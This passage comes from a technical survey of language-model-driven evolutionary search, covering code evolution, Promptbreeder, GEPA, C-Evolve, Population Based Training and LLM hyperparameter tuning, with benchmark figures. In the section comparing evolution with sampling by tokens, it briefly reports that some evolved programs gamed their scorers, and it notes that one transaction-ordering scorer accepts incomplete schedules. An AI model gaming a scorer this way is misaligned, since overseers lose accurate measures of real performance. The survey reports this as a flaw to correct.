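Tuning still depended on evolution, because it improved structures that earlier rounds of the same search had produced. But the result suggests that a designer could stop a run earlier and use 24 tests for tuning instead. The evidence covers only mathematical tasks, and programs with few adjustable constants would benefit less.

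### Public and private contest scores

On the contest problems, the searches used only a public score. AtCoder judges entries on private test cases, which the researchers used as a held-out test. They rescored the best programs from 30 pairings of framework and problem and compared each with its starting program. In about three in ten pairings, the public score had risen while the private score had fallen.

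On one problem, OpenEvolve's final program gained 1,606 private rating points over its starting point, while ShinkaEvolve's lost 1,610. On another, three of the four frameworks ended with a lower private score than they started with. The problem predicted such losses better than the framework did.

A program can score lower on the private cases than on the public ones without having cheated. Among a hundred candidates, some will do well on the public cases by chance, and a search that keeps the top scorer is likely to pick one of them.

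### Mutation without selection

Selection and mutation act together in all the EvoTrace runs, so it is hard to tell which one causes the same code to keep recurring. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, removed selection. They gave a language model a short program, asked for a mutated version, accepted any valid answer regardless of performance, and repeated this for 300 steps.

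The programs steer an agent around a grid with instructions such as "if there is a wall ahead, turn left; otherwise move forward". To separate structure from detail, the researchers reduced each program to a skeleton that keeps the conditions, loops and sequence but drops the particular sensors, directions and actions. "If there is a hazard on the right, move forward; otherwise turn right" therefore has the same skeleton as the first example.

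The comparison chains used a classical mutation operator, which replaces a random branch of the program with a randomly generated one. The table gives averages per chain.

| What produced the mutations | Different programs | Different skeletons |
|---|---|---|
| Classical random mutation | about 270 | about 143 |
| Model asked for "exploratory modifications" | 269 | 140 |
| Model asked for "minor but meaningful modifications" | 52 | 6 |
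| Model asked for a "slightly restructured" program | 44 | 16 |
| Model asked for "a small mutation" | 52 | 1.7 |

These four instructions came from a larger experiment with 50 wordings and three starting programs, for a total of 150 chains. In 87% of those chains, the model produced fewer than 20 different skeletons in 300 steps, so over 93% of its mutations returned to a structure the chain had already visited. Some chains ended by alternating between two programs.

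Asking for a small mutation may explain the last row of the table, since such a request calls for little change to the structure, but it does not explain why a request for restructuring produced so few structures. Results also varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as six programs with a single skeleton, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning switched on produced up to 225 skeletons, more than the classical method. However, Gurkan and colleagues ran only one chain for each combination of model and prompt in that comparison, and the 150 main chains all used one small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

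A search that can produce more program structures does not necessarily produce better ones. *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search* (2026) describes a search for codes that protect quantum computers from errors. After five mutations, a language model arrived at a simplifying idea that the usual random edits to a program's syntax could not have produced. A classical genetic algorithm still beat the language model by 47% on one measure, with far fewer tests, but the genetic algorithm's codes did much worse on a measure of overall quality that it was not set to optimise.

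### What the pull of the model means for inheritance

The second term of the Price equation covers changes between parent and child, including a tendency towards familiar forms. Suppose that 20% of the programs in a population use a greedy method, which always takes the best immediate step, and that these programs score as well as the rest. Every program leaves one child. The model rewrites 30% of the non-greedy programs as greedy ones, but only 5% of the greedy programs as something else.

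In the next round, 43% of the programs are greedy. The whole rise comes from mutation. The covariance term is zero because greedy programs left as many children on average as the others. If this continues, the share settles at about 86%. Even if selection worked against greedy programs, so that they left 10% fewer children than the others, the share would still settle at about 83%.

A form may therefore dominate an archive because the model tends to write it. A child can also resemble its parent without inheriting anything from it, because both resemble what the model usually writes. A chain run without selection, using the same model and prompt, can show how common the form becomes on its own. Selection is then needed to explain only the difference between the form's frequency in that chain and in the archive. Gurkan and colleagues recommend such chains for a different purpose, finding prompts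 that sustain exploration. They leave open how far selection can overcome the model's tendencies.

### Baselines without selection of parents

AlphaEvolve's developers did not test a version that built on earlier programs chosen at random. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) came close to this test with one of its two baselines. The simpler baseline repeatedly prompts a model for a solution from scratch and keeps the best. The other, sequential sampling, generates programs in batches, and each prompt after the first batch includes a few programs chosen at random from those in the previous batch that ran successfully. On the mathematical problems, each batch had 20 programs and each of these prompts included three.

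In sequential sampling, every program that runs has the same chance of being shown to the model, regardless of its score. The model sees the scores and can learn from them, but the search selects only at the end, when it keeps the best program. The table shows how often each baseline matched or beat an evolutionary system. AIDE is a system for machine-learning competitions.

| Tasks and budget | Evolutionary system | Repeated sampling | Sequential sampling |
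|---|---|---|---|
| 9 mathematical problems, $20 each | ShinkaEvolve | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| 10 contest problems, 50 programs each | ShinkaEvolve | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| 10 machine-learning competitions, 24 hours each | AIDE | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The way people set up a problem often mattered more than the search method. On one inequality, AlphaEvolve had lowered the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem to allow a larger class of functions, ShinkaEvolve and the two baselines all reached 0.3482. Hints in the prompt also mattered. On circle packing, ShinkaEvolve found its best known result in all three runs with its standard expert prompt, but in only one of three without the hints.

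They also searched for sequences of model calls that answer competition mathematics questions. Every search method chose sequences that did worse on new questions than asking the model several times and taking the most common answer. The searches tested each candidate on only 30 questions, three times each, so the selection depended heavily on luck.

These results weaken the case for elaborate rules for choosing parents, at least on modest budgets, but they do not show that a long search is unnecessary. On the eleven-dimensional sphere problem, AlphaEvolve reached 593 spheres, while the two baselines reached 438 and ShinkaEvolve 402. ShinkaEvolve was also run only once on each mathematical problem.

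### Counting the cost of each attempt

Evolution does better in other comparisons. In *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026), which searches for programs to manage mobile networks, evolution kept improving over 64 attempts, while repeated prompting gained little after the first few. However, an evolutionary prompt contains earlier programs as well as the task, so each attempt usually uses more tokens.

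Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*. With GPT-5 mini, one evolutionary attempt used about as many tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) as six independent samples. The researchers gave both methods the same number of tokens, removed programs that had gamed the scorer, and compared the results on 15 combinations of task and evolutionary system. In 12 of them, evolution won by 5% or less or lost slightly. In the other three, all on a Heilbronn problem, it won by 23% to 28%.

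Evolution's advantage over sampling also depended on the model. On a task of planning data transfers between cloud providers, it was at most 5% with GPT-5 mini but more than 50% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The main comparison may also understate the advantage, because it stopped when the independent samples ran out. By then sampling had nearly levelled off while evolution was still improving, and in mathematics even a small improvement can be a new record.

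### Keeping programs different

The best evidence that search design helps comes from *LEVI* (Tanveer, 2026), a system built to counter convergence. LEVI starts each search with several programs, telling the model to use a fundamentally different algorithm for each one. It keeps even the poor ones, because they may lead to programs that edits to a single starting program would not reach. Its archive is a version of MAP-Elites that sorts programs by features such as their loops and branches.

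Tanveer gave LEVI and three other frameworks the same small model and 750 tests per run. On a task that involved ordering database transactions, LEVI's final score was 67.6, compared with 59.9 for OpenEvolve and 54.4 for GEPA. Another task involved running jobs on cheap cloud machines that may be withdrawn at any time. LEVI came close to its best score on that task after about 50 tests, while OpenEvolve needed more than 600 to approach that score.

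Without the varied starting programs, LEVI's score fell from 68.3 to 62.8 on the first task and from 50.2 to 42.3 on the second. That version also lacked the archive calibration, so the missing starting programs may not explain the whole drop. Sorting the archive by cruder features barely changed the score on the first task but lowered it by five points on the second, where several quite different algorithms were worth keeping.

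In a third task, balancing work across processors, the model directly influenced which programs the search found. With only the small model, the search stalled at a score of 57.2, and its best programs all had the same structure. When the search occasionally called a larger model to propose an approach unlike any in the archive, the score reached 63.9.

These experiments suggest that much of the benefit of a good design comes from the variety of candidates it supplies for selection. However, they are Tanveer's own tests and compare LEVI with other evolutionary systems rather than with repeated sampling. The second task is more reliable evidence than the first, because Oved and colleagues found that the scorer for a transaction-ordering task from the same benchmark collection accepts incomplete schedules.

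### Longer runs and larger programs

A run of 100 iterations is short compared with Klarna's search of nearly 6,000 programs with AlphaEvolve. EvoTrace's mathematical runs typically found their best program about three-quarters of the way through, so some might have improved further with more iterations. In the median run, the share of restored lines grew by about 0.3 percentage points per iteration. At that rate, it would pass 100% within a few hundred iterations, so it must level off, but the EvoTrace runs are too short to show where.

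Short comparisons can also pick the wrong winner. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three evolutionary systems 40 times on each of five tasks, with 200 iterations per run. On the cloud-transfer task, EvoX had the lowest expected score from a single run but the highest from the best of 40. Extra iterations did not always help. On the transaction-ordering task, one system did best with about 40 iterations per run, and the rest of its budget would have been better used on new runs.

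Most of the programs were also short, and a computer could score them automatically, often within minutes. Tanveer acknowledges that LEVI's approach of making many cheap mutations becomes less attractive when each test takes hours, as in training a model. In a large codebase, a single edit changes a much smaller share of the program, and tuning a few constants may achieve far less than it did on the Heilbronn problem.

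## How Promptbreeder and GEPA select prompts

In Promptbreeder, a Google DeepMind system from 2023, each variant contains task prompts, which tell a language model how to answer questions, and a mutation prompt, which tells the model how to rewrite the task prompts. When the task prompts survive, so does the mutation prompt. In FunSearch, by contrast, the instructions for rewriting programs stay fixed, and in AlphaEvolve they evolve in a separate database.

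### Promptbreeder's unit and tournament

*Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023) describes a search that copies or overwrites whole units. Each unit usually holds two task prompts and one mutation prompt, and in some runs also a few worked examples. The model reads a question with the first task prompt and writes out its working, then reads that working with the second task prompt and gives an answer.

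Promptbreeder starts with a plain description of the task, such as "Solve the math word problem, giving your answer as an arabic numeral". It adds a random mutation prompt and a random "thinking style", such as "Let's think step by step", and the model writes a task prompt from the combined text. Promptbreeder repeats this to create a population of 50 varied units.

In each generation, Promptbreeder pairs the units at random and scores each one on 100 randomly chosen training questions. The winner stays as it is, and a mutated copy of it overwrites the loser. A run typically lasts 20 to 30 generations.

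These contests are noisy. If one unit can answer 82% of all possible questions and its opponent 80%, and each is tested on its own random 100, the better unit wins a little under two-thirds of the time. It wins more often when the difference is larger. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Promptbreeder's best evolved prompt was the word "SOLUTION" followed by a stray quotation mark. It scored 83.9% on the test questions, compared with 80.2% for the best prompt from OPRO, a rival method.

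### How the mutation prompts change

For each copy, Promptbreeder picks one of nine mutation operators at random. The basic one joins the mutation prompt M to the parent's task prompt P and takes the model's reply as the new task prompt:

P′ = LLM(M + P)

Two other operators, known as hypermutation, change the mutation prompt first. One of them rewrites it:

M′ = LLM(H + M)

Promptbreeder changes a unit's mutation prompt in two ways. One gives the model the fixed instruction "Please summarize and improve the following instruction:" followed by the current mutation prompt. The other has the model write a new mutation prompt from the task description and a thinking style, without using the current one. In both cases, the model immediately uses the new mutation prompt to rewrite the unit's task prompt, so the child's score reflects the new mutation prompt's effect.

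Most of the remaining operators do not use the mutation prompt. One shows the model a correct worked answer and asks what the instruction must have been. Another has the model continue a list of the lineage's past best prompts. A third lists the current prompts from worst to best but tells the model that they are ordered from best to worst, because otherwise the new prompt was too similar to the last one on the list.

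On GSM8K, 42% of the children produced with a fresh mutation prompt scored higher than their parents, compared with 23% when the model rewrote the inherited mutation prompt and 12% for direct mutation. The most successful operator discarded the inherited mutation prompt, so these results are weak support for the idea that mutation prompts improve as they are passed down.

The list of the best evolved mutation prompts raises a similar doubt, because the run may have sorted existing instructions more than it improved them. The top prompt improved a task prompt 24% of the time, but it has the same wording as H, which the designers wrote. The third is almost identical to an instruction in the starting set.

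Removing hypermutation lowered fitness on most of the tasks tested, though these were small runs with ten units. Fitness fell most when every unit started with the plain task description instead of varied versions of it.

### Second-order selection and hitchhiking

A mutation prompt is not used to answer questions, so it has no score of its own. It can spread because it produces good task prompts, which is second-order selection. It can also spread because it happens to be paired with a good task prompt that it did not produce. Geneticists call the same effect among neighbouring genes hitchhiking.

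Suppose a unit starts with an unusually good task prompt and a mutation prompt that makes every task prompt worse. The unit wins its first contests, and its children replace the losers, carrying copies of the mutation prompt. Selection acts against the mutation prompt only when those children start losing. Some of the children come from operators that don't use the mutation prompt, but any success they have still helps it survive.

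Task prompts can hitchhike too. In the best pair for one set of addition and subtraction problems, the second prompt was "You know what's cool? A million dollars." When units included worked examples, the score depended mainly on the examples, and the task prompts often drifted into nonsense, such as "The mutant" and "mutant" in one unit. A strange prompt may not be useless, given how well "SOLUTION" did, but there was little selection pressure against these.

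Promptbreeder's crossover weakens the link between a mutation prompt and the task prompts it produces. After a mutation, there is a 10% chance that a task prompt from another unit replaces the child's own, while the child keeps its mutation prompt. A mutation prompt can then lose a good task prompt that it produced, or be paired with one that it played no part in producing.

### Why the size of the contest matters

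Two hypothetical mutation operators start from equally good task prompts. Operator A always raises the score by 1 point. Operator B raises it by 10 points with probability 0.2 and otherwise lowers it by 10, so its average child scores 6 points below the parent.

If each operator produces one child, A's child wins 80% of the time. If each produces ten and only the best of the twenty survives, B wins whenever at least one of its ten children is a big gain, which happens with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%.

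| Children per operator | Chance that B's best child beats A's | Average change in B's best child |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | −6.0 |
| 3 | 49% | −0.2 |
| 4 | 59% | +1.8 |
| 10 | 89% | +7.9 |

Which operator persists therefore depends on both the size of the contest and the number of survivors. If the search kept the best ten of the twenty children, about eight would come from A and two from B.

Promptbreeder compares units two at a time, which favours cautious operators like A. The effect is milder than in the example because a winning unit keeps its place even if its child turns out badly. The published success rates have the same bias because they measure how often a mutation prompt helps but not by how much, so A would score 100% and B 20%.

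### Inherited mutation rates in digital organisms

Earlier experiments on digital evolution had shown that selection through such short contests can fail to produce the best long-term results. *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation* (Clune, Misevic and colleagues, 2008) used Avida, a simulated world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for space. The researchers first ran populations of 3,600 programs for about 15,000 generations, each at one of 15 fixed mutation rates. A rate of about 4.6 mutations per copy gave the highest final fitness.

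They then let each program inherit its own rate, with small random changes. All the populations ended far below the best rate, whether they started above or below it. Their final fitness was billions of times lower than that of populations held at the best fixed rate.

Short-term competition explains the result. Most mutations that have any effect do harm immediately, while helpful ones take time to appear. When programs with the best long-term mutation rate competed against identical programs that never mutated, the non-mutating programs drove them extinct in fewer than 40 generations in all 50 runs.

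The inherited mutation rates also depended on the shape of the problem. They settled close to the best value on a simplified problem where small steps led steadily to better designs, but fell far below it when a wide stretch of worse designs lay in between. In one such case, the best long-term rate took over the population in 149 of 250 contests against a rate a quarter as high. It took over in 242 when one of the faster-mutating programs started beyond the worse designs, so that its lineage did not have to wait for a lucky mutation.

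A changing environment can instead favour more frequent or larger mutations. *Variable Mutation Rates as an Adaptive Strategy in Replicator Populations* notes that theory predicts low mutation rates in constant environments, but that poorly adapted populations could benefit from higher ones. *Mutation Size Optimizes Speciation in an Evolutionary Model* reports that selection favoured larger mutations in simulated proteins when the environment shifted faster or further. A prompt search usually keeps the same task throughout, so it is closer to a constant environment.

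Each Promptbreeder unit inherits a temperature, which controls how random the rewriting model's output is and so acts much like a mutation rate. It starts between 1 and 2 and shifts by up to 0.2 with each copy. If prompts behave like Avida's programs, selection could push the temperature too low, although a language model's rewrites are not random changes and 20 to 30 generations is a short run. Clune and colleagues expected high fixed rates to outperform inherited ones on many complex problems, which is an argument for letting the designer set the mutation operator.

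### How GEPA rewrites a prompt

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, does keep its rewriting instruction fixed, but it gives the rewriting model much more to read. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, a paper they revised in 2026, apply it to systems with one or more modules, each with its own prompt. In a system that answers questions from Wikipedia, for example, one module summarises the first search results, another writes a second search query and another gives the answer. A candidate is the complete set of prompts for such a system. One cycle runs as follows:

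1. GEPA picks a parent from its pool of candidates, and one module to change. It takes the modules in turn.
2. It runs the parent on three training tasks and records an execution trace, which includes each module's input, reasoning and output. The evaluator returns a score and written feedback, such as a compiler's error message or a list of documents that the search missed.
3. A language model reads the module's current prompt, the traces and the feedback. It reflects in writing on what went wrong and proposes a new prompt for that module.
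4. GEPA runs the child on the same three tasks and discards it unless it scores higher than its parent.
5. It scores a successful child on a separate validation set of up to 300 tasks and adds it to the pool.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average score on the validation set.

In the Wikipedia system, the original prompt for the second query was a one-line instruction to produce a query from the question and the summary. The evolved version adds guidance that a score alone could not have provided. It explains that the first search often covers only one of the things the question asks about, and that the second should look for what is missing. For example, if the summary gives the population of a parish but the question is about the wider region, the query should name the region.

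GEPA changes one module's prompt at a time but scores and copies the whole candidate. A new prompt that makes its own module's output look better but spoils the final answer will usually fail at step 4. GEPA can still copy a poor prompt along with good prompts in the other modules until it revises that module. Changing one module at a time is optional. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) applied GEPA to agent harnesses and, on a benchmark of command-line tasks, let the reflecting model revise the whole target at once.

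### Pareto selection

GEPA picks the next parent from the candidates that score best on at least one validation task, so the parent may not have the best average. In this invented example, four candidates have scores out of 10 on four tasks.

| Candidate | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average | Chance of being the parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 9 | 8 | 8 | 3 | 7.0 | 50% |
| Q | 6 | 9 | 7 | 2 | 6.0 | 25% |
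| R | 2 | 3 | 4 | 9 | 4.5 | 25% |
| S | 8 | 8 | 7 | 3 | 6.5 | 0% |

P leads on two tasks and Q and R on one each, so GEPA picks P as the parent half the time and Q and R a quarter of the time each. S has the second-best average but is never a parent, because P does at least as well on every task. R has the worst average, but GEPA keeps it because it contains something that works on task 4. The method resembles MAP-Elites, with validation tasks in place of kinds of solution.

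GEPA uses up to 300 validation tasks, far more than the maximum of five metrics that Google Cloud recommends for AlphaEvolve. It weights candidates by the number of tasks they lead on, which helps keep the search focused because a candidate that got lucky on one task will seldom become a parent.

Agrawal and colleagues compared Pareto selection with two other rules on four tasks, using the small open model Qwen3 8B. The average score before any search was 48.8%. Always choosing the best candidate raised it to 54.9%, keeping the best four to 54.0%, and Pareto selection to 61.3%. In one run that always chose the best candidate, the search found a single improvement, then tried to improve on it without success until the budget ran out.

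These results suggest that the rule for choosing parents matters, at least for prompts. However, the comparison does not include random selection of parents, which did well in the code experiments of Gideoni and colleagues.

### GEPA against reinforcement learning

The reinforcement-learning method in the comparison was GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which has the model attempt each task several times and adjusts its weights to favour attempts that score above their average. Both methods started from Qwen3 8B. A run here means one attempt at one task, including the scoring.

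| Task | Before | GRPO, 24,000 runs | GEPA | GEPA's runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions over several articles) | 42.3% | 43.3% | 62.3% | 6,871 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9% | 35.9% | 38.6% | 3,593 |
| HoVer (finding evidence for claims) | 35.3% | 38.7% | 52.3% | 7,051 |
| PUPA (protecting private data in queries) | 80.8% | 86.7% | 91.9% | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3% | 38.0% | 32.0% | 1,839 |
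| LiveBench-Math | 48.7% | 51.3% | 52.0% | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2% | 48.9% | 54.9% | 3,936 |

GEPA scored higher than GRPO on five of the six tasks, by 19 points on HotpotQA but by less than one on LiveBench-Math. On the sixth, AIME-2025, GRPO scored six points higher.

The paper's headline figure of up to 35 times fewer runs comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 runs. Over complete searches, GEPA used 3 to 13 times fewer runs. It used most of its runs for validation, and the reflecting model learned from only a small share of them.

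GEPA also received more information than GRPO. On HotpotQA, its feedback named the documents that the system still had to find, while GRPO learned only from a score. This is an advantage of learning through language, but someone has to write an evaluator that explains its scores. In these tests, GRPO trained only a small set of added weights. When Agrawal and colleagues used it to train all the weights on a simplified HoVer task, the gap between GEPA and GRPO was similar.

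Prompts that GEPA evolved with Qwen3 8B also worked on GPT-4.1 Mini, raising its average score by 9 points. Prompts evolved with GPT-4.1 Mini itself raised it by 12 points.

*P^2O* (2026) combines prompt evolution with reinforcement learning. It uses GEPA to find prompts that help a model solve hard problems, then trains the model to solve them without the prompts. During the search, prompts written by a stronger model averaged 24.4% on hard problems, compared with 16.2% for prompts the model wrote for itself. But the weaker model kept only a fraction of that gain after training, because the stronger model's prompts led to reasoning that it could not yet produce unaided. GEPA had selected prompts by how well the model performed while using them, although the aim was to improve its performance without them.

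### Later tests of GEPA

Some of GEPA's gains come from how answers are formatted. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) reports that GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's score on the MATH-500 set of mathematics problems from 85.2% to 90.8%. The evolved prompt told the model to give only the final answer, in the format the scorer required, so near-matches became exact matches. This is useful when another program must read the answer, but it does not make the model better at mathematics. The gain held on new problems, though it came from a single optimisation run.

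A prompt's layout can also reduce accuracy. When Agrawal and colleagues reversed the reward, GEPA found a prompt that mixed the formatting instructions with trivia about honey and dolphins. That prompt cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME-2025 from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model ended its replies with the words "final answer" instead of a number.

Long, specific prompts are a second concern. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), GEPA evolved a command-line agent's prompt on one set of tasks and then on another. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 and then to 195, and most of it was lessons about particular tasks. Some details appeared to be copied from the first set of tasks, and the prompt did not transfer well to new ones.

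GEPA's rewriting instruction encourages this by telling the reflecting model to collect "all niche and domain specific factual information" and put it in the prompt. Steps 4 and 5 should remove details that do not help, but a useless line can survive if it is in the same prompt as a useful one. But *When Does GEPA Merge Help?* (2026) limited how much the reflecting model could write and concluded that longer output can carry useful information, at least on instruction-heavy tasks.

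That paper's main subject is Merge, GEPA's form of crossover. Merge takes two candidates that share an ancestor but have improvements in different modules, and combines the improved prompts. In the original tests, Merge raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by one point and lowered Qwen3 8B's by more than two. Across about 2,200 candidates in the later study, reflection gave better results per step than Merge on all five tasks and with both models.

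GEPA's validation could also be more efficient. *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) tries more rewrites in parallel and runs 20 full validations instead of GEPA's 30. One or another of its versions did best in seven of ten combinations of model and dataset. According to the paper, GEPA also spends compute on running the parent even when all the parent's answers are correct. A parent that solves 80% of tasks will get all three training tasks right about half the time, and then no child can beat it at step 4.

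### Selecting prompts for a group

GEPA's pool can contain prompts with complementary strengths, but GEPA returns only one candidate. *C-Evolve* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) evolves a group of three prompts. A model answers each question separately with each prompt, and a vote decides the final answer. For free-text answers, a language model picks the most representative of the three.

C-Evolve keeps up to ten prompts on each of three islands. It first selects prompts on their individual scores, then switches to group scores. In each round of this second stage, it forms ten groups by taking one prompt from each island and scores each group's joint answers. A prompt's voting score is the average score of the groups it belonged to. C-Evolve blends this with the prompt's earlier score, which gets 80% of the weight, and removes the lowest-scoring prompt from any island with more than ten.

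The voting score rewards prompts for being in good groups, which doesn't quite measure what they add. A prompt that always agrees with both its partners adds nothing to the vote but still gets the full group score. Comparing rivals on the same island partly corrects for this, because they all draw their partners from the same two islands. If one prompt's groups average 44% and another's average 41% over many rounds, the difference probably comes from the prompts themselves. A single round is weak evidence, since each prompt appears in only about one group. When Li and colleagues credited each prompt with its best group instead of its average, accuracy on IFBench dropped from 42.9% to 38.4%.

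The table compares C-Evolve's main result on IFBench with the researchers' own version of AlphaEvolve, which selected prompts on individual scores.

| Selection | Island 1's best prompt | Island 2's best prompt | Island 3's best prompt | The three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual scores (AlphaEvolve) | 41.2% | 36.7% | 37.1% | 41.2% |
| Group scores (C-Evolve) | 40.5% | 39.8% | 38.8% | 43.9% |

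Individual selection produced the best single prompt, and group selection produced the best group. The groups' scores differ by eight questions out of 294. This may not all be due to how well the prompts work together, because C-Evolve's three prompts also score slightly higher on average when used alone. On HotpotQA, C-Evolve scored 70.7% and GEPA's published prompts scored 65.7%, but C-Evolve ran three prompts for every question and GEPA ran one.

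C-Evolve copies single prompts, so the prompt is the unit of selection, but the success of groups determines which prompts survive. The islands also keep a selfish prompt from spreading the way the selfish parts did in the Price equation example. A prompt competes with others on its island, while its partners come from the other two islands. If it makes the group's answers worse, its own score falls, and it gains nothing from lowering its partners' scores. The separation is incomplete because some prompts migrate between islands.

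## How settings and agent configurations are selected

Unlike a prompt, which stays the same while a search tests it, a neural network changes throughout its training, so a search over training settings has to decide when to compare the candidates. Comparing them early can eliminate the one that would have finished best. Researchers encountered this problem with Population Based Training (PBT), a 2017 DeepMind method that compares networks repeatedly while they train.

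### Population Based Training

Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, trained between 10 and 80 networks at once, each with its own weights and settings. In one version, the method ranks the networks by performance at intervals. It replaces each network in the bottom 20% with a copy of a random network from the top 20%, multiplies each of the copy's settings by 0.8 or 1.2, and continues training.

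*Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* (2026) writes the copying step as

θ′ = θ\*, h′ = h\* + σξ

where θ\* and h\* are the weights and settings of the better network, ξ is random noise and σ is the size of the noise. The weights pass to the copy unchanged, so PBT is a case of what Frank calls heritable learning. Only the settings mutate.

PBT changes the settings during training, so it finds a schedule for them instead of a single fixed value. It can also select on a measure that ordinary training cannot optimise directly, such as BLEU, a standard score for translations. On a set of 3D games, agents trained with PBT averaged 106% of human performance, compared with 93% for the same number of agents with random, fixed settings. On English-to-German translation, PBT reached a BLEU score of 22.65, compared with 22.30 for settings that experts had tuned heavily. *A Generalized Framework for Population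 Based Training* (Li, Dalibard and colleagues, 2019) presents a version that works with any model architecture and uses it to train WaveNet, which synthesises speech.

### How early comparisons remove the better run

The learning rate controls the size of each adjustment to a neural network's weights. Lowering it usually improves performance immediately, because the network settles into the nearest good solution, but smaller adjustments also make it harder to reach a better solution further away.

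| | Learning rate | Score halfway | Score at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 0.01 | 70 | 74 |
| Run B | 0.1 | 62 | 80 |

A search that compares the runs only at the end keeps run B. If the search compares them halfway instead, run B copies run A's weights and learning rate, the copied rate is changed to 0.008 or 0.012, and both runs finish near 74. The rate could rise again, but getting from 0.01 back to 0.1 would take 13 increases of 20%. The run with the higher rate would also have to survive each comparison, when it would probably be behind.

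*Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect with 32 agents learning to control simulated bodies. The table shows the reward on a two-legged walking task. In random search, the agents start with random settings and never copy one another.

| | After 50 million steps | After 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 3,309 | 7,005 |
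| PBT | 3,822 | 3,870 |

Population-based training (PBT) was ahead early and then hardly improved. After a billion steps, it was also behind random search on three of the other four tasks and about level with it on the fourth.

Besides low learning rates, repeated copying can hurt PBT by filling the population with near-identical networks. In another test, this sometimes made PBT do worse than agents that trained independently, even though all the agents had the same fixed settings and PBT copied only weights. PBT's bias towards quick gains is the same one that pushed inherited mutation rates too low in Avida's digital organisms.

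### Selecting for later performance

The simplest remedy is to compare the runs less often. Doulazmi and colleagues found that this helped, but the best interval was 50 million steps on one task and 25 million on another. Longer intervals also waste more computing time on poor runs.

*Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (Dalibard and Jaderberg, 2021) introduces FIRE PBT, which scores some runs by how good a starting point they provide for later training. It divides the runs into groups. The first group follows ordinary PBT, so its learning rates soon fall. For each run in the second group, a separate evaluator copies the run's weights, trains them with the settings of the first group's best run, and records how fast the score rises. A faster rise gives the second-group run a higher fitness.

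In the example above, an evaluator would copy run B's weights, which score 62, and train the copy at run A's rate of 0.01. If the copy's score quickly passed 70, run B would survive, and its weights would move into the first group and continue training at the lower rate. This resembles second-order selection because run B survives based on what its copy achieves.

FIRE PBT assumes that, of two networks with similar scores and settings, the one improving faster will end up better. On ImageNet, a standard image-classification test, a network reached 71.7% accuracy when trained on PBT's schedule, 76.5% on FIRE PBT's and 76.6% on a hand-tuned one. FIRE PBT used 18 of its 50 workers as evaluators.

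Doulazmi and colleagues considered the assumption strong and preferred to measure long-term performance directly. Their method, MF-PBT, uses four groups of eight agents, with selection every 1, 10, 25 and 50 million steps respectively. When a slow group copies from a better agent in a faster group, it takes only the weights and combines them with the settings of its own best agent. A low learning rate therefore cannot spread to the slow group along with good weights. MF-PBT scored 9,545 on the walking task after a billion steps, and it did better than a version that always copied settings along with weights.

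### Language-model agents and classical tuning

A language model can also choose settings, using prior knowledge of which values usually work. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compares nine methods, each given 24 hours to improve the training of a small language model. The task came from autoresearch, Andrej Karpathy's project in which an agent edits training code. Each trial trained the small model for five minutes and measured how well it predicted unseen text, in bits per byte (lower is better). The starting settings scored about 0.991.

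| Method | What it can change | Best score, average of three runs |
|---|---|---|
| TPE (classical) | 14 settings | 0.9768 |
| CMA-ES (classical) | 14 settings | 0.9785 |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | the training code | 0.9814 |
| Agent with Claude Opus 4.6 | the training code | 0.9770 |
| Centaur with Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 |

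CMA-ES is an evolutionary method that keeps an average configuration, a step size and a covariance matrix, which records how settings vary together among good configurations. It uses these to generate new configurations, then updates all three based on how those configurations perform. It can learn, for example, that a deeper network needs smaller batches of data to fit in memory.

The agent limited to 14 settings did worse than random search because it changed the settings very little between trials, with an average step about a seventh as long as TPE's. LLAMBO, another language-model method, had the opposite problem. In its two versions, 48% and 61% of trials ran out of memory, compared with 56% for random search and 11% for TPE, even though the model was given the results of earlier trials.

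Agents did much better when they could edit the code. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) makes the related point that an agent that only adjusts numbers within a fixed architecture offers little beyond classical tools. Claude Opus 4.6 scored almost the same as TPE, with a difference far smaller than the variation between runs. However, the 24 hours did not include the language models' response time. The study covers one small task, and newer models may do better.

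The best method, Centaur, combined the two approaches. CMA-ES ran the search, but on 30% of trials the language model received CMA-ES's internal state and could replace its proposal. In one case the model changed a batch size from 61 to 64, which suits the hardware better. Increasing the language model's share to 80% of trials worsened the score to 0.9902 with Qwen3.5-27B.

In a run that Ferreira and colleagues examined, the language model proposed 32% of the trials but only 25% of those that set a new best score, so its proposals were no more likely to do so than those of CMA-ES. They may have helped indirectly, because CMA-ES also used their results.

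### EvoMAS and the configuration of a team

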